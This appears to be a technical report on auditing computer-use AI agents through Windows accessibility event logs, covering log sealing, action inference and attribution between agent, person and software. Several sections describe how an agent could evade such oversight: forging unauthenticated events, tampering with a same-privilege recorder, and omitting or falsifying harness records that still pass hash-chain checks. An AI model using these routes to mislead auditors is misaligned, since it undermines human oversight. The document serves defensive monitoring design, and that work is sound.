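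MITRE wrote this about window messages and does not mention WinEvents. Its example is a program that prints secret information whenever it receives a button event. An event log only stores events, so the harm would be a false entry rather than a leaked secret.

The underlying problem remains, though, because NotifyWinEvent takes no signature or other credential as an argument, and Microsoft describes no check that the reported change took place. The recorder's callback receives no proof of origin either. This design is reasonable for a screen reader, since an application that sent false events would mostly make itself harder to use.

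How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. If the harness offers only clicks and keystrokes, and the agent cannot start a program of its own, it can influence the log mainly by operating the interface, and those are the actions the auditor wants to see. If the agent has a command line or a scripting tool, its code runs in the user's session alongside ordinary applications, and the event system does not distinguish between them. The log can still catch mistakes and careless summaries, because an agent that is merely wrong about what it did has no reason to interfere with the record. But the log is weak evidence against an agent that may be trying to mislead the auditor.

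The recorder, like the events, is vulnerable to tampering. Windows prevents programs with lower privileges from sending messages to programs with higher ones or installing hooks in them. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control*, this protection does not apply between applications at the same privilege level. A recorder started normally under the agent's account runs at the agent's level, so Windows does not protect it from the agent in this way. A log file in that account's folders is also vulnerable.

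### When the agent and the auditor read the same labels

An honest agent can still cause trouble for an auditor if it gets its information from the accessibility layer. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) presents a set of tools that give agents this access, mainly on macOS. Before each step, the software gathers candidate targets from the accessibility tree, with their names, states and supported actions. If the agent chooses a button that can be pressed through the accessibility layer, the software presses it that way, without a mouse click. It then reads the interface again to check whether the state changed. When the tree is not good enough, the software falls back on text recognition, and then on the image itself.

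With these tools, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed 50.0% of a set of macOS tasks within 100 steps, compared with 41.1% without them. The gain was about ten percentage points in applications that provided proper descriptions of their important controls, and under six in those that did not. These gains give developers a good reason to build agents that read accessibility data. As more of them do so, agents and their auditors will more often depend on the same descriptions.

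Suppose the accounting program has two icon buttons, one that saves a draft and one that sends a payment. The developer copied the code for the first button to make the second and forgot to change its accessibility name, so both are named "Save draft". The agent presses the payment button, and the company pays a supplier. The agent reports that it saved a draft, the harness log contains a press on "Save draft", and the event log contains an invoked event for "Save draft", so all three records agree and none of them shows the payment.

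Suppose one button in 200 has a wrong accessibility name, and an agent working from screenshots misidentifies one button in 200 for unrelated reasons. The agent and the event log would then both be wrong about the same press only once in 40,000 presses. If the agent instead takes the name from the accessibility layer, a wrong name makes both wrong, which happens once in 200 presses. Agreement between the agent's report and the log then still gives the auditor evidence that the agent pressed the button it claims to have pressed, but hardly any evidence that the button did what its name suggests.

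Liu and colleagues acknowledge that accessibility data can be missing, incorrect or out of date, and propose stronger checks of the accessibility tree against recognized text and images. An auditor with screenshots could make the same comparison, at least for the presses that matter. Automatic checks of the names alone will not find every error. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* used a list of keywords to find uninformative descriptions, and concedes that the list misses descriptions that are "fluent but wrong", such as "Save draft" in this case.

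Confirmations have a similar problem. When a program asks Chromium to press a button through the accessibility layer, the browser has to reply before it knows the outcome. It therefore returns "success" if the request seems valid, even though the press may fail. The harness may store that reply as the result. An event log adds evidence of what happened, because most of Chromium's events depend on an actual change in the accessibility tree. But the browser produces both the reply and the event, so the event does not independently confirm the reply.

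### Where to put the recorder

Microsoft publishes a list of the Windows security boundaries it intends to defend with updates. The list includes the boundaries between user accounts, between logon sessions and between virtual machines. It excludes the separation between an administrator and the kernel, because administrators can turn off security features. It also excludes User Account Control, the prompt for administrator consent. Microsoft treats User Account Control as an additional layer of defense and does not promise to fix ways to bypass it.

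The agent should therefore run without administrator rights, under an account that cannot write to the log, and the stored log should belong to someone else. Newer versions of Windows can provide an account reserved for the agent, which makes it easier to restrict the agent this way.

However, the recorder cannot run entirely outside the agent's session. Microsoft specifies that a program using SetWinEventHook receives events from processes on the current desktop, so a recorder in another session or on another machine would miss the agent's events. The practical solution is to split the recorder into a small listener, which runs on the agent's desktop and does the lookups, and a collector, which stores the entries under another account or, better, outside the agent's virtual machine. The virtual-machine boundary on Microsoft's list concerns access from one guest machine to another, so it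 would separate the agent from a collector in a second virtual machine.

The listener may need special rights. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* explains that assistive technologies need access to processes with higher privileges than an ordinary application has. Windows grants this access through a status called UIAccess, after checking the program's digital signature. A security setting can also restrict UIAccess to programs in protected locations such as the Program Files folder. These rules make the listener harder to interfere with, but they don't authenticate the events it receives, which still come from ordinary applications in the agent's session.

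Exporting log entries promptly limits the damage if the agent's machine is compromised. Suppose the listener sends each entry to the collector within a second, and the compromise happens at 14:10. The entries about the account number from 14:07 are already on the collector, out of reach, but anything recorded after 14:10 is suspect. The listener should also send a regular signal that it is still running, so that the collector can detect if the listener stops.

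### Sealing the log

Once the entries have reached the collector, hash chaining can protect them. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' actions from a separate machine, computes a fingerprint for each row of its log from three things:

fingerprint of row n = hash(fingerprint of row n − 1, the number n, the contents of row n)

To verify the log, a program repeats the calculation from the first row and reports the first mismatch. It can distinguish between a gap in the numbering, a broken link and an altered row.

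The chain alone doesn't reveal whether entries have been removed from its end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes an audit log for AI agents that design genetic sequences, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If a log of 20,500 entries loses its last 83, the remaining 20,417 still verify. An administrator who controls both the log and the program that verifies it could also change the log and recalculate the whole chain. Detecting either case requires someone outside the administrator's control to hold the latest fingerprint and the number of entries.

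Desktop logs raise a privacy problem too, since they can contain customers' names and whatever the agent typed. *aiAuthZ* computes its fingerprints from digests of the contents, so an operator can later erase the contents and the chain of fingerprints will still verify. If an event log did the same, a company could delete old account numbers and still have evidence that the other entries are intact. The auditor would lose the account numbers, so the company would have to keep them for longer than the time in which a dispute might arise.

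If the collector also signs the entries, the agent should not be able to access the signing key. A valid signature then shows that the collector accepted the entry in that form, but not that the event happened or that the field had the right name.

Dai and colleagues tested this limit. They added a hash chain to the record of the coding harness aider and made the harness falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records still passed the chain's verification, because the chain had sealed the false versions from the start. Comparing them with the record from outside the harness exposed all 28 as false.

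The same would be true of an event log. If the accounting program sends a wrong label, the collector will preserve it unchanged, and the file can still reach the top level of the integrity scale. Sealing also doesn't help with events that never arrived. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that combines hash chains with fingerprints published on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

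Zhao and colleagues give a short proof of this last point. They compare two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent followed the rules throughout. In the other, it also broke a rule once, and the party under audit left that action out of the log. The signed logs are identical, so any method that uses only the log must give the same result for both histories. If the result is that the agent followed the rules, it is wrong for the second history. The proof assumes that the audited party can omit actions, which is true of a harness log by default. It is also true of an event log if the operator runs the listener or chooses which events it registers for.

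An operator who controls the listener, the collector and the signing key could also replace the entire log. Dai and colleagues could check their own record against outside copies because the model provider had stored a copy of every call. They retrieved 708 of these copies, and each matched their record byte for byte. Accessibility events have no such outside copy, so an auditor who does not trust the operator has to arrange, before the agent starts, for someone else to hold the collector and its key. The auditor also has to inspect the listener.

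## From interface changes back to actions

Even in a genuine, unaltered event log, most entries describe changes in controls rather than the actions an auditor wants to know about. A value-change event for an amount field could mean that the agent typed or pasted a number, or that the accounting program recalculated the field by itself. The auditor has to form a hypothesis about why the control changed and test it against the surrounding events.

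How hard it is to infer an action from interface changes depends on how precisely the auditor needs to describe the action. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides computer use into four levels. The lowest is the operation, such as a click or a keypress. The second is what the operation does and what changes as a result, such as selecting a button, which closes a dialog box. The third is the method, such as editing a paragraph in a document, and the highest is the goal, such as scheduling a meeting. Clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S are different operations, but both save the document.

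An event log mostly records results, such as a dialog box closing. An auditor often cannot determine which operation produced a result, but rarely needs to know whether the agent used the mouse or the keyboard. A log of raw keystrokes records operations but not their results. Shift+H types a capital H in a text field, but with a screen reader running it can move to a heading instead, so an auditor cannot tell from the keystroke alone what changed.

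### An invoice for 1,250

Someone tells an agent to set the amount on an invoice to 1,250 and press Save. Afterwards, the event log contains six lines. The log is invented, but its event types all exist in Windows.

| Line | Time | Event | Control | Value at lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:15:02.104 | Foreground | Window "Invoice 2071" | None |
| 2 | 10:15:02.391 | Focus | "Amount", text field | 1,150 |
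| 3 | 10:15:03.016 | Value change | "Amount", text field | 1,250 |
| 4 | 10:15:03.844 | Focus | "Save", button | None |
| 5 | 10:15:03.875 | Invoked | "Save", button | None |
| 6 | 10:15:04.202 | Dialog box opened | "Accounts", dialog box | None |

The next table assumes that the events are genuine and that nobody else was using the computer.

| Line | What it establishes | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
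|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice's window came to the front | The agent opened the invoice or switched to it | Whether the program brought the window forward by itself |
| 2 | The amount field received the focus and contained 1,150 | The agent clicked the field or tabbed to it | Whether the program puts the focus there whenever an invoice opens |
| 3 | The field's value changed, and the field contained 1,250 when the recorder looked | The agent replaced 1,150 with 1,250 | Whether the agent typed or pasted the number, and whether the field briefly held another one |
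| 4 | The focus moved to the Save button | The agent was about to save | Whether the agent moved the focus or the program did |
| 5 | Something activated the button | The agent pressed Save | Whether it used the mouse, the keyboard or the accessibility layer, and whether the program accepted the command |
| 6 | A dialog box opened a third of a second later | The program was responding to the press on Save | Whether the dialog box contained a confirmation, a question or an error |

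The auditor can infer more by reading the lines together. The field contained 1,150 when it received the focus and 1,250 less than a second later, and the new number matches the one in the instruction. A program recalculating the field would be unlikely to arrive at that number, so the auditor can reasonably conclude that the agent changed the amount. But the instruction can also mislead, because someone who knows that the agent was supposed to save the invoice will easily assume the dialog box is a confirmation.

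The dialog box might have contained "Invoice saved", "This period is closed. Save anyway?" or "Could not reach the server". The log would have the same six lines in each case, because the recorder looked up only the dialog box's name, not its text. If the agent stopped at the question about the closed period, every line in the log would be correct, but the stored invoice would still have the old amount.

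None of the lines shows that anything was saved to disk. In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, a test of how well AI models understand changes on a Linux desktop, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) distinguish between what is visible on the screen, an application's hidden state (such as unsaved edits) and persistent state (such as saved files). They point out that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ on the screen by a single character in the title bar.

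Windows raises a name-change event when a window's title changes, so if the accounting program marks unsaved invoices with an asterisk in the title bar, the log could show the asterisk disappearing after the press on Save. This would be better evidence of a save than the invoked event, although the accounting program writes the title too. To be certain, an auditor has to look at the stored invoice, or at least at a system log of file access. If the program keeps its data on a company server, the agent's computer may have no invoice file, and the auditor needs the server's database.

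### When the obvious reading is wrong

The invoice may also have a field for the total including tax. When the amount changes to 1,250, the program sets the total to 1,500, and the log contains a value-change event for each field. An auditor who only counted value changes would wrongly conclude that the agent had edited both. Typed text goes to the control that has the keyboard focus, so if the focus was still in the amount field when the total changed, the agent did not type the total.

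This rule can fail in both directions. A harness may be able to set a field's value through the accessibility layer without moving the focus there, so a change without focus could still be the agent's work. A program can also edit the focused field, for instance by rounding the number the agent typed. Testing a copy of the program can resolve many of these cases.

Autofill leaves a similar pattern, but makes it harder to decide what counts as the agent's action. When the agent picks a supplier from a list, the program fills in the address, payment terms and bank account number, so the log contains one selection event and several value changes. The agent performed only one action, but the auditor can't dismiss the other changes as the program's doing, because the payment will go to the account number the program filled in.

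The labels that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues use suit this case because they separate an action from its consequence. Here the action was selecting a list item, and the consequence was the change in the account number. Timing does little to confirm this reading, however. Autofill could change four fields within a few milliseconds, but so could a script that the agent wrote.

A click may also have no effect. Suppose the agent presses Save on an invoice while a required field is empty, and the program ignores the press without showing a message. The log could then contain two state changes, for the click and the release, and an invoked event, with nothing after them. A successful save would leave the same log if the program raises no event afterwards, so the log is poor evidence that the agent saved the invoice, though it is good evidence that the agent pressed the button.

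Typing and pasting can be easier to tell apart. If a field raises an event after every keystroke, typing 1250 produces four value changes (1, 12, 125 and 1250), while pasting it produces one. Even if a slow recorder reads 1250 every time, the four events suggest typing. But some programs may report a change only when the focus leaves the field, and in those programs a single event could come from either method. The difference can help an auditor trace a wrong number, because a pasted number must have come from somewhere else, such as another invoice.

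How well the log captures a drag depends almost entirely on the application. Microsoft lists events for starting a drag, canceling it, entering or leaving a possible target, and dropping. Together these events identify the dragged element and the target, so an application that raises them gives the auditor unusually complete evidence. If the application doesn't raise them and the agent drags a file from one folder to another, the log may show only that an item disappeared from one list and a similar item appeared in another. Cutting and pasting the file, or deleting it and creating a new one with the same name, could leave the same entries. The log captures window moves more reliably because Windows itself reports when they start and end.

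### Reading actions back from screenshots

Several research groups have measured how well actions can be inferred from screenshots instead of events. Pillai and colleagues recorded people doing office work on a Linux desktop and extracted 2,732 pairs of screenshots, one from just before an action and one from about a second later. A reviewer kept the 1,550 pairs that pointed to one particular action. In the other 43%, the second screenshot did not clearly reflect the action, or more than one action could explain the change. An event log might settle some of these cases, since it can identify the control and include steps between the two screenshots.

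The researchers gave the remaining pairs to eight AI models in July 2026, without telling them what the person was trying to do. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications, to score how well each model recognized the type of action. The best scores were 0.96 for clicks, 0.95 for text entry, about 0.75 for drags and 0.66 for key commands. No model identified the exact keys for more than 46% of the key commands. One likely reason is that different keys can have the same effect, a problem that an auditor with only events would also face.

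Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGUI*, gave models the simpler task of identifying which action had changed a web page: a click, typing or a selection. The best of 28 model configurations was right 75.0% of the time, and 65.4% when it also had to identify the typed text or selected option correctly. The researchers had shrunk the screenshots, and larger ones gave better results.

They also gave one model black images instead of the screenshots. Its accuracy at identifying the type of action fell only from 57.5% to 43.1%, well above the 33.3% expected from random choice, probably because it could guess which actions were common. An auditor who knows how agents usually behave could fill gaps in a log the same way, and would be most likely to guess wrong when the agent did something unusual.

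A model trained for this task can do much better. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one on more than 600,000 changes on web pages, each paired with the action that caused it. In a test, the model correctly identified 91.7% of actions, including the position of a click or the text typed. Its accuracy was 95% for clicks and 86% for typing. The test data came from the same automated browsing as the training data, so the test was probably easier than identifying actions in an unfamiliar accounting program.

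Even 91.7% accuracy per action is low for a whole run. If errors are independent, the chance of inferring 20 actions without a mistake is 0.917 to the power of 20, or about 18%. An auditor needs far fewer correct inferences to find out who changed one invoice amount than to reconstruct a whole afternoon.

One way to test a reconstruction is to replay it and check whether the same result follows. *A11y-CUA Dataset* verified that its recordings were detailed enough to replay sessions accurately. But its recorder stored keystrokes and mouse actions. An auditor with only an event log would have to infer those actions before replaying them.

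### UIScope, the closest precedent

*UIScope* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2020) presents a system that records accessibility events to investigate attacks on human users. The system also addresses the gap between pressing Save and writing a file in the invoice example.

Windows can log which files and network connections a program opens, but if a browser has been running all day, an investigator has to consider each of the hundreds of websites it contacted as a possible cause of a suspicious transfer. In the paper's example, an office worker named Bob clicks a "Get iPad" button on a page from a phishing email. An invisible "Transfer" button from the bank's website lies on top of it, and the click sends company money to the attacker. The system log contains the browser's connections. The interface record also shows that the page had two buttons in the same place, which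 helps an investigator see that Bob was tricked rather than stealing from the company.

UIScope works in five steps:

1. A collector subscribes to three UI Automation events: Focus, Invoke and the selection of an item. With each event it stores details of the control, such as its name, type and position, and a copy of the accessibility tree.
2. Another collector uses Event Tracing for Windows, the system's built-in logging service, to record system events such as file and network operations.
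3. The software compares each copy of the tree with the previous one. It attributes whatever appeared or disappeared to the control that the user operated.
4. When a program first opens a file or a connection, the software links this to the program's most recent interface event.
5. It links later reads and writes to the same control, even if the user has moved on. A download that continues while Bob reads his email therefore stays linked to the click that started it.

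If the accounting program stored its invoices as local files, UIScope could link the opening of the invoice file to the press on Save. An auditor would have evidence that the save reached a file, but not of the amount in it. UIScope did not subscribe to value changes, so its record would include the number 1,250 only if a copy of the tree did. If the agent typed 1,520 and corrected it before leaving the field, the record might never contain 1,520.

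Comparing trees assumes that a user performs only one action at a time and that the changes that follow are responses to it. This is reasonable for a person with one mouse. But an agent's script can operate several controls before the program has finished responding to the first, and the software comparing the trees could then attribute a change to the wrong control.

Even a correct link can give a false impression of what the user meant to do. In one of the paper's simulated attacks, a game on a web page has the user press Enter to steer a bird. A window opens with its OK button already focused, so the keypress activates the button and lets a malicious program run. The user did press OK, but was only trying to play the game. The same could happen to an agent if a dialog box opened while it was typing.

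#### What the trial measured

Yang, Ma and colleagues ran UIScope for a week on seven Windows computers while their owners worked as normal. Over 463.4 hours it collected 473,029 interface events with their trees, which took up 3.05 MB an hour on average. One computer produced three quarters of the events, so the average alone is a poor basis for planning storage. The system events took up around another 210 MB a week.

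The researchers also replayed recorded work in 14 applications, with and without the interface collector. The collector slowed 13 of them by less than 1%. In FileZilla, a file-transfer program, the work took 41.1 seconds with the collector and 34.5 without it, a 19% increase that the researchers attribute to the program's customized UI Automation code. Anyone recording an agent's work would therefore benefit from testing the recorder on the applications the agent will use.

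UIScope's accuracy was tested on 12 programs with little or no background activity. An automation tool performed each operation, such as opening or saving a file, three times, and the system events common to all three runs were taken as the correct answer. UIScope linked 99.97% of these events to the right interface events. Using timestamps alone, without tracing files and connections back to when the program first opened them, it linked 97.41%.

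Chrome was harder because websites keep loading material in the background. The figure for Chrome was 94% to 96% with ten websites and about 87% to 92% with thirty. Advertising networks and other widely used services accounted for many of the false links.

These percentages measure how well UIScope linked system events to interface events, not what share of users' actions it captured. For the accuracy tests, the researchers chose the operations and already knew which interface events belonged to them. Nobody separately listed everything the seven users did during the week, so there is no total to compare with the 473,029 events. If a click raises no interface event, the linking rule assigns any file the click opens to the previous control, so the record would look complete but contain a false explanation.

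The researchers assume that the accessibility system and the system log are trustworthy and that nobody can tamper with the logs. This is a stronger assumption for an agent that can run its own code, since it could raise false accessibility events. They also acknowledge that an attacker could use a timer to open a connection later, when the user is doing something else. An agent could cause the same error without bad intent. If it schedules a backup for five o'clock as instructed, the software could attribute the backup's connection to whichever button was pressed last before five.

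### From single actions to tasks

After identifying the actions, an auditor still has to group them into tasks. If an agent processed 80 invoices, the auditor needs to know which amount and which press of Save belong to invoice 2071. Researchers in robotic process mining face a similar problem when they study recordings of office workers to find repetitive routines that software could take over. Their recordings already contain actions such as "click button" and "edit field", so, unlike an auditor with an event log, they don't have to identify the actions first.

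*Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2020) splits such a recording by looking for loops. If a worker repeatedly clicks "New Record", fills in three fields and clicks "Submit", the return from "Submit" to "New Record" marks the start of another round. The paper measures the error in each segment by how many actions one would have to add, remove or replace to turn it into the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

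| Recording | True segments | Segments found | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine artificial logs without mistakes | 100 to 2,000 per log | All | 0 |
| Copying student records into a web form | 50 | 50 | 0.059 |
| Filling in reimbursement requests | 50 | 50 | 0.095 |
| Both office tasks, one after the other | 100 | 100 | 0.078 |
| Both office tasks, alternating | 100 | 50 | 0.331 |

When the two tasks alternated, the method merged each student record with a reimbursement request. An agent that works on an invoice and an email at the same time could cause the same problem.

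The researchers also tried the method on recordings of two university employees who processed scholarship applications in their usual way. One employee confirmed that the routines found in their recording were correct. The method found no correct routine in the other recording, because that employee kept switching between worksheets just to look at them. An agent that checks several windows before each entry might leave a similar log, even though such checking is good practice.

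Errors in grouping are also common when an AI model does the labeling. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared a model's labels with manual ones for 2,342 actions by people and agents. Average agreement was between 77% and 87%, depending on the type of label. Of the 136 method-level errors they examined, 93.4% concerned where one method ended and the next began. In the other 6.6%, the model chose the right boundaries but the wrong method. The model could answer "unknown" when the evidence was insufficient, and an auditor should keep that option too.

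de Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli (2025), in *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation*, tested how mistakes affect the grouping. They took the nine artificial logs and introduced noise at levels from 0.1 to 0.4. At level 0.1, a program interfered at one step in ten on average, and each time it was equally likely to delete the next action or insert a random one. The more noise there was, the less well the recovered routines fitted the known ones. An older technique left more than three quarters of its routines without a single matching execution at every noise level, and even without noise. The new method avoided this problem, but someone has to tell it which actions complete a task, such as saving a file or sending an email.

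Splitting the log at completed actions is risky in an audit. Suppose the agent enters 1,520 on invoice 2071, closes the window without saving, then opens invoice 2072, enters 1,250 and saves. If Save marks the end of a task, both invoices end up in the same segment, and the abandoned entry looks like part of the successful one. When De Leoni and colleagues tested their method on a company's log, they avoided such cases by removing the many tasks that had no proper ending because the user had closed the window. Filtering reduced the log from 13,001 task executions to 6,142.

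Leno and colleagues likewise deleted actions that a later one had clearly overwritten, such as copying one text and then another without pasting the first. This makes sense for automating the normal procedure. But an auditor may be looking for what these methods discard, such as a wrong account number that the agent later corrected, so any cleaning should be done on a copy of the log.

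## Whose action it was: agent, person or software

The invoice example assumed that nobody else was using the computer, which is often untrue in an office. An accountant may answer emails while the agent works in another window, a password manager may fill in a field, and the accounting program updates some fields by itself. The auditor therefore also has to establish who or what caused a recorded change, which is called attribution.

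A WinEvent identifies the window and thread where something changed, but not who or what changed it. In Yosifovich's first listing from Scorpio Software, a terminal window captures the mouse and releases it 109 milliseconds later, which looks like an ordinary click. Both lines contain the process name WindowsTerminal.exe because the terminal owns the window. Yosifovich presumably clicked there by hand, but a program that simulated a click could have left the same two lines. Other lines show Task Manager creating and destroying items, probably because it was refreshing its own list. These lines have the same fields as the click, and none of the fields gives the cause.

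### One tick, several possible causes

Suppose a company requires an employee to phone a supplier before ticking the box marked "Verified". After a fraudulent payment, an auditor finds an entry in the event log showing that the state of "Verified" changed to checked at 14:07:52.310 in the process accounts.exe.

The agent may have clicked the box and broken the rule. The accountant may have clicked it, with or without phoning anyone. Or the accounting program may have ticked it automatically because the new account number had a valid format, in which case the program is badly configured and neither the agent nor the accountant is at fault. The process is accounts.exe in all of these cases because that program owns the box.

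Checking where the focus was, as with the invoice total, helps only a little. The box may already have had the focus, and a focus event doesn't show whether the agent or the accountant clicked.

An auditor needs another record to identify the cause. The following table shows what three such records would contain.

| What ticked the box | Harness log | Record of mouse and keyboard input | Account that owns the process, if the agent has its own |
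|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, with a simulated click | A click request | A click marked as software-generated | The agent's |
| The agent, through the accessibility layer | A command to the control | Nothing | The agent's |
| The accountant, with the mouse | Nothing | An unmarked click | The accountant's |
| Another automation tool | Nothing | A marked click, or nothing | The account in whose session the tool is working |
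| The accounting program | Nothing | Nothing | The account that started the program |

Sometimes the agent and the person cause a change together, because they share the desktop's keyboard focus. For example, the agent may be typing an account number when the person clicks on a chat window, so the last four digits end up in a message to a colleague. The harness log would contain only a request to type the whole number, and the event log would show a value change in the chat window that looks like the person's own typing.

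### Matching events to the harness log

The simplest method is to compare times. If the harness sent a click at 14:07:52.268 and the checkbox became ticked 42 milliseconds later, the agent probably ticked it. If the recorder stored the checkbox's position, the auditor can also check whether the requested click coordinates were inside it.

Timing alone is a weak basis for matching changes to the agent's actions. Suppose the agent acts once every five seconds and the auditor attributes to it any change in the half-second after each action. Those windows cover a tenth of the run, so if the accountant makes 30 changes at unrelated moments, about three will be wrongly attributed to the agent. A 100-millisecond window would reduce the expected errors to 0.6, but it would also miss changes the agent made whenever the program responded slowly. Scripts make matching harder because their changes can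 be spread over several seconds.

The larger problem is that this method again relies on the agent's own software. If the harness log omits a click, the resulting change has no match in the log, and the accountant is likely to be blamed for it. Such omissions can be accidental, as the gaps in SWE-agent's records were.

A match is therefore more useful than the lack of one. If the operator's own log contains a click on "Verified", the operator can't easily argue that an employee ticked the box. If it doesn't, the auditor has only the operator's word that the agent didn't tick it.

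### Marks on synthetic input

Windows can provide some evidence about input that doesn't come from the harness. A program can install a hook, a function that Windows calls when a certain kind of message or input occurs. Microsoft provides low-level hooks for the keyboard and the mouse, which run just before the input enters an application's queue. (Older "journaling" hooks, designed for recording and replaying input, are unsupported from Windows 11 onward.)

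The data passed to a low-level hook includes a flag that Windows sets if software generated the input. Windows sets it when a harness simulates a click with the SendInput function, but not when the accountant presses a mouse button. A second flag marks input from a program running at a lower privilege level. A recorder that stores these flags along with the accessibility events could show that a click flagged as software-generated preceded the tick on "Verified", which would be fairly good evidence that the accountant didn't tick it by hand.

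The mark would not show which program generated the click. Remote-support tools, macro programs, the on-screen keyboard and dictation software can all generate marked input, so an employee who works by voice may leave the same marks as an agent. People with disabilities are more likely to use such software, so an auditor who attributed every marked click to the agent would misattribute their work more often than other people's. A harness can attach its own number to the input it sends, but any other program can attach the same number.

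The opposite error is also possible. If the agent works in a virtual machine and the harness controls that machine from outside through a virtual keyboard and mouse, Windows inside the machine receives what looks like input from ordinary devices, so the agent's clicks would have no mark.

Input also has to pass through the hook to leave a trace. If the agent ticks the box through the accessibility layer, as agents with the Tactile tools do where they can, there is no click to mark. The same is true if a script sends a click message directly to the program's window. An auditor who finds a tick with no input before it can probably rule out the accountant's mouse and keyboard, but can't tell whether the agent or the accounting program ticked the box.

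A program that installs a hook after the recorder has started can also keep some input from reaching a recorder that uses hooks. Microsoft explains that Windows puts each new hook at the front of a chain and that, for many types of hook, each hook function can either pass the input to the next or withhold it.

### A separate account and session

A more reliable approach is to keep the agent and the person apart. If the agent has its own Windows account and works in its own session, attribution no longer depends on judging clicks one by one:

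1. The agent signs in under its account and gets a desktop that the accountant's mouse and keyboard don't control.
2. It starts its own copy of the accounting program, and that process belongs to the agent's account.
3. A recorder on the agent's desktop receives events from that desktop only. For each event, it looks up the account that owns the process and stores it in the log.

The entry for "Verified" would then contain the agent's account as well as accounts.exe, which would rule out a click by the accountant at their own desktop.

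It would not rule out the accounting program, which can still tick the box automatically. Changes can even come from another computer, for example when a colleague edits a supplier's entry that the agent has open. The program then refreshes the form, and the agent's session produces a value-changed event for a number the agent never touched. An auditor who assumed that the account name showed who made the change would blame the agent.

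The accounting program may also have its own user names. If the agent signs in to the program with the accountant's password, the company's database will record the agent's changes under the accountant's name, even if Windows keeps the two separate. The agent therefore needs its own account in the program as well as in Windows.

### Microsoft's agent workspace

The main deployed example of this separation is the agent workspace in Windows 11. Microsoft built it for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in ordinary applications. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the applications that Copilot Actions uses run under the agent's account, not the signed-in person's. In a log from that workspace, the account that owns a process would therefore be useful evidence of whose action it was.

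According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), each agent has its own account and its own workspace, which in the preview runs in a separate Windows session, so two agents should be distinguishable from each other as well as from the user. Because the agent counts as a second user, a person who tries to shut down the computer while Copilot Actions is active may get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC," which Microsoft lists as a known issue.

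The separation deliberately allows an exception, because users can monitor the agent in its workspace and take over from it. If the accountant takes over and ticks "Verified", the click happens in a program that belongs to the agent's account, and an auditor would attribute it to the agent unless some record shows when the accountant took control. These moments matter more than most because people are likely to step in when the agent is stuck or about to do something sensitive.

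#### What Microsoft says a log should do

The same support page says, under non-repudiation, that Microsoft wants all of an agent's actions to be observable and distinguishable from a user's. It also lists the principle that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities and that "Windows should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log."

This is close to what an auditor needs, which is an agent's own account and an operating system record to check it against. But the sentence describes what Windows should be able to do, and the page doesn't specify the log's format, list its contents or give a release date. Another principle is that administrators and the system should have no special access to an agent, which belongs to its owner. Microsoft doesn't explain how a company's own recorder would fit with that principle.

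Microsoft's later announcements make stronger claims. *Copilot on Windows* (2025) called the workspace "auditable" when Windows Insider testers began to receive it in November 2025. A day later, *Preparing for what's next* (2025) stated that Windows attributes all actions in the workspace to a distinct agent identity, and promised that administrators could observe them with familiar account and event-log tools. "Event log" here means the Windows system log, not a recording of accessibility events, and the announcement doesn't list which actions would appear in it. The log might show that the agent's account started the accounting program but have no entry for the tick on "Verified".

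#### What had shipped by late 2026

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), software that restricts which files and network addresses an agent can use. MXC offers several kinds of isolation, including process isolation, which keeps the agent's code in the user's environment, and session isolation, which gives the agent its own account and separates its desktop, clipboard and input devices from the user's. Session isolation also makes it harder for one session to inject input into the other.

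Microsoft promises "full auditability" for session isolation, but it planned to support only non-interactive sessions in the first release. This seriously limits its use for logging computer-use agents, which need a desktop with windows they can click on.

MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*), but the feature meant to tell agents from people was not ready. According to the company's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Windows would "soon" enable Entra, Microsoft's identity service, to help make that distinction. In November, *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) listed new controls for agents on company PCs as still in preview. Those controls detect which agents are installed and can block a computer that has an unapproved one, but they would not help determine whether an agent or a person ticked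 a box.

Companies could also give an agent its own computer. Windows 365 for Agents, which became generally available in 2026, runs the agent on a Cloud PC, a Windows machine in Microsoft's data centers. Nobody else normally works on that machine, so this is the cleanest available way to separate the agent's actions from a person's. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a preview feature that lets these agents use a company's on-premises applications under their own identities, so an agent would not have to use the accountant's password.

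| Feature | Status by late 2026 | Help with attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace with its own account and session | Experimental; off until an administrator enables it | Separates the agent from the user, except after a takeover |
| Tamper-evident log with which Windows verifies agents' actions | A stated principle | Would provide a second record, with unspecified contents |
| MXC | Generally available | Limits what an agent can reach; process isolation leaves the agent in the user's environment |
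| MXC session isolation | Announced in June, for non-interactive sessions first | Attributes activity to a distinct account |
| Entra telling agents' activity from users' | Announced as coming "soon" in October | Intended for this purpose |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available | Puts the agent on a separate machine |

Many agents will continue to work in the user's own session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes such a coding agent and says that Windows can tag the agent's processes and tokens (a token records a process's account and rights) for attribution. These tags would help identify the agent if it runs a command that deletes a file, but probably not if it clicks in an accounting program that the user had already opened, because that program's process is not one of the agent's.

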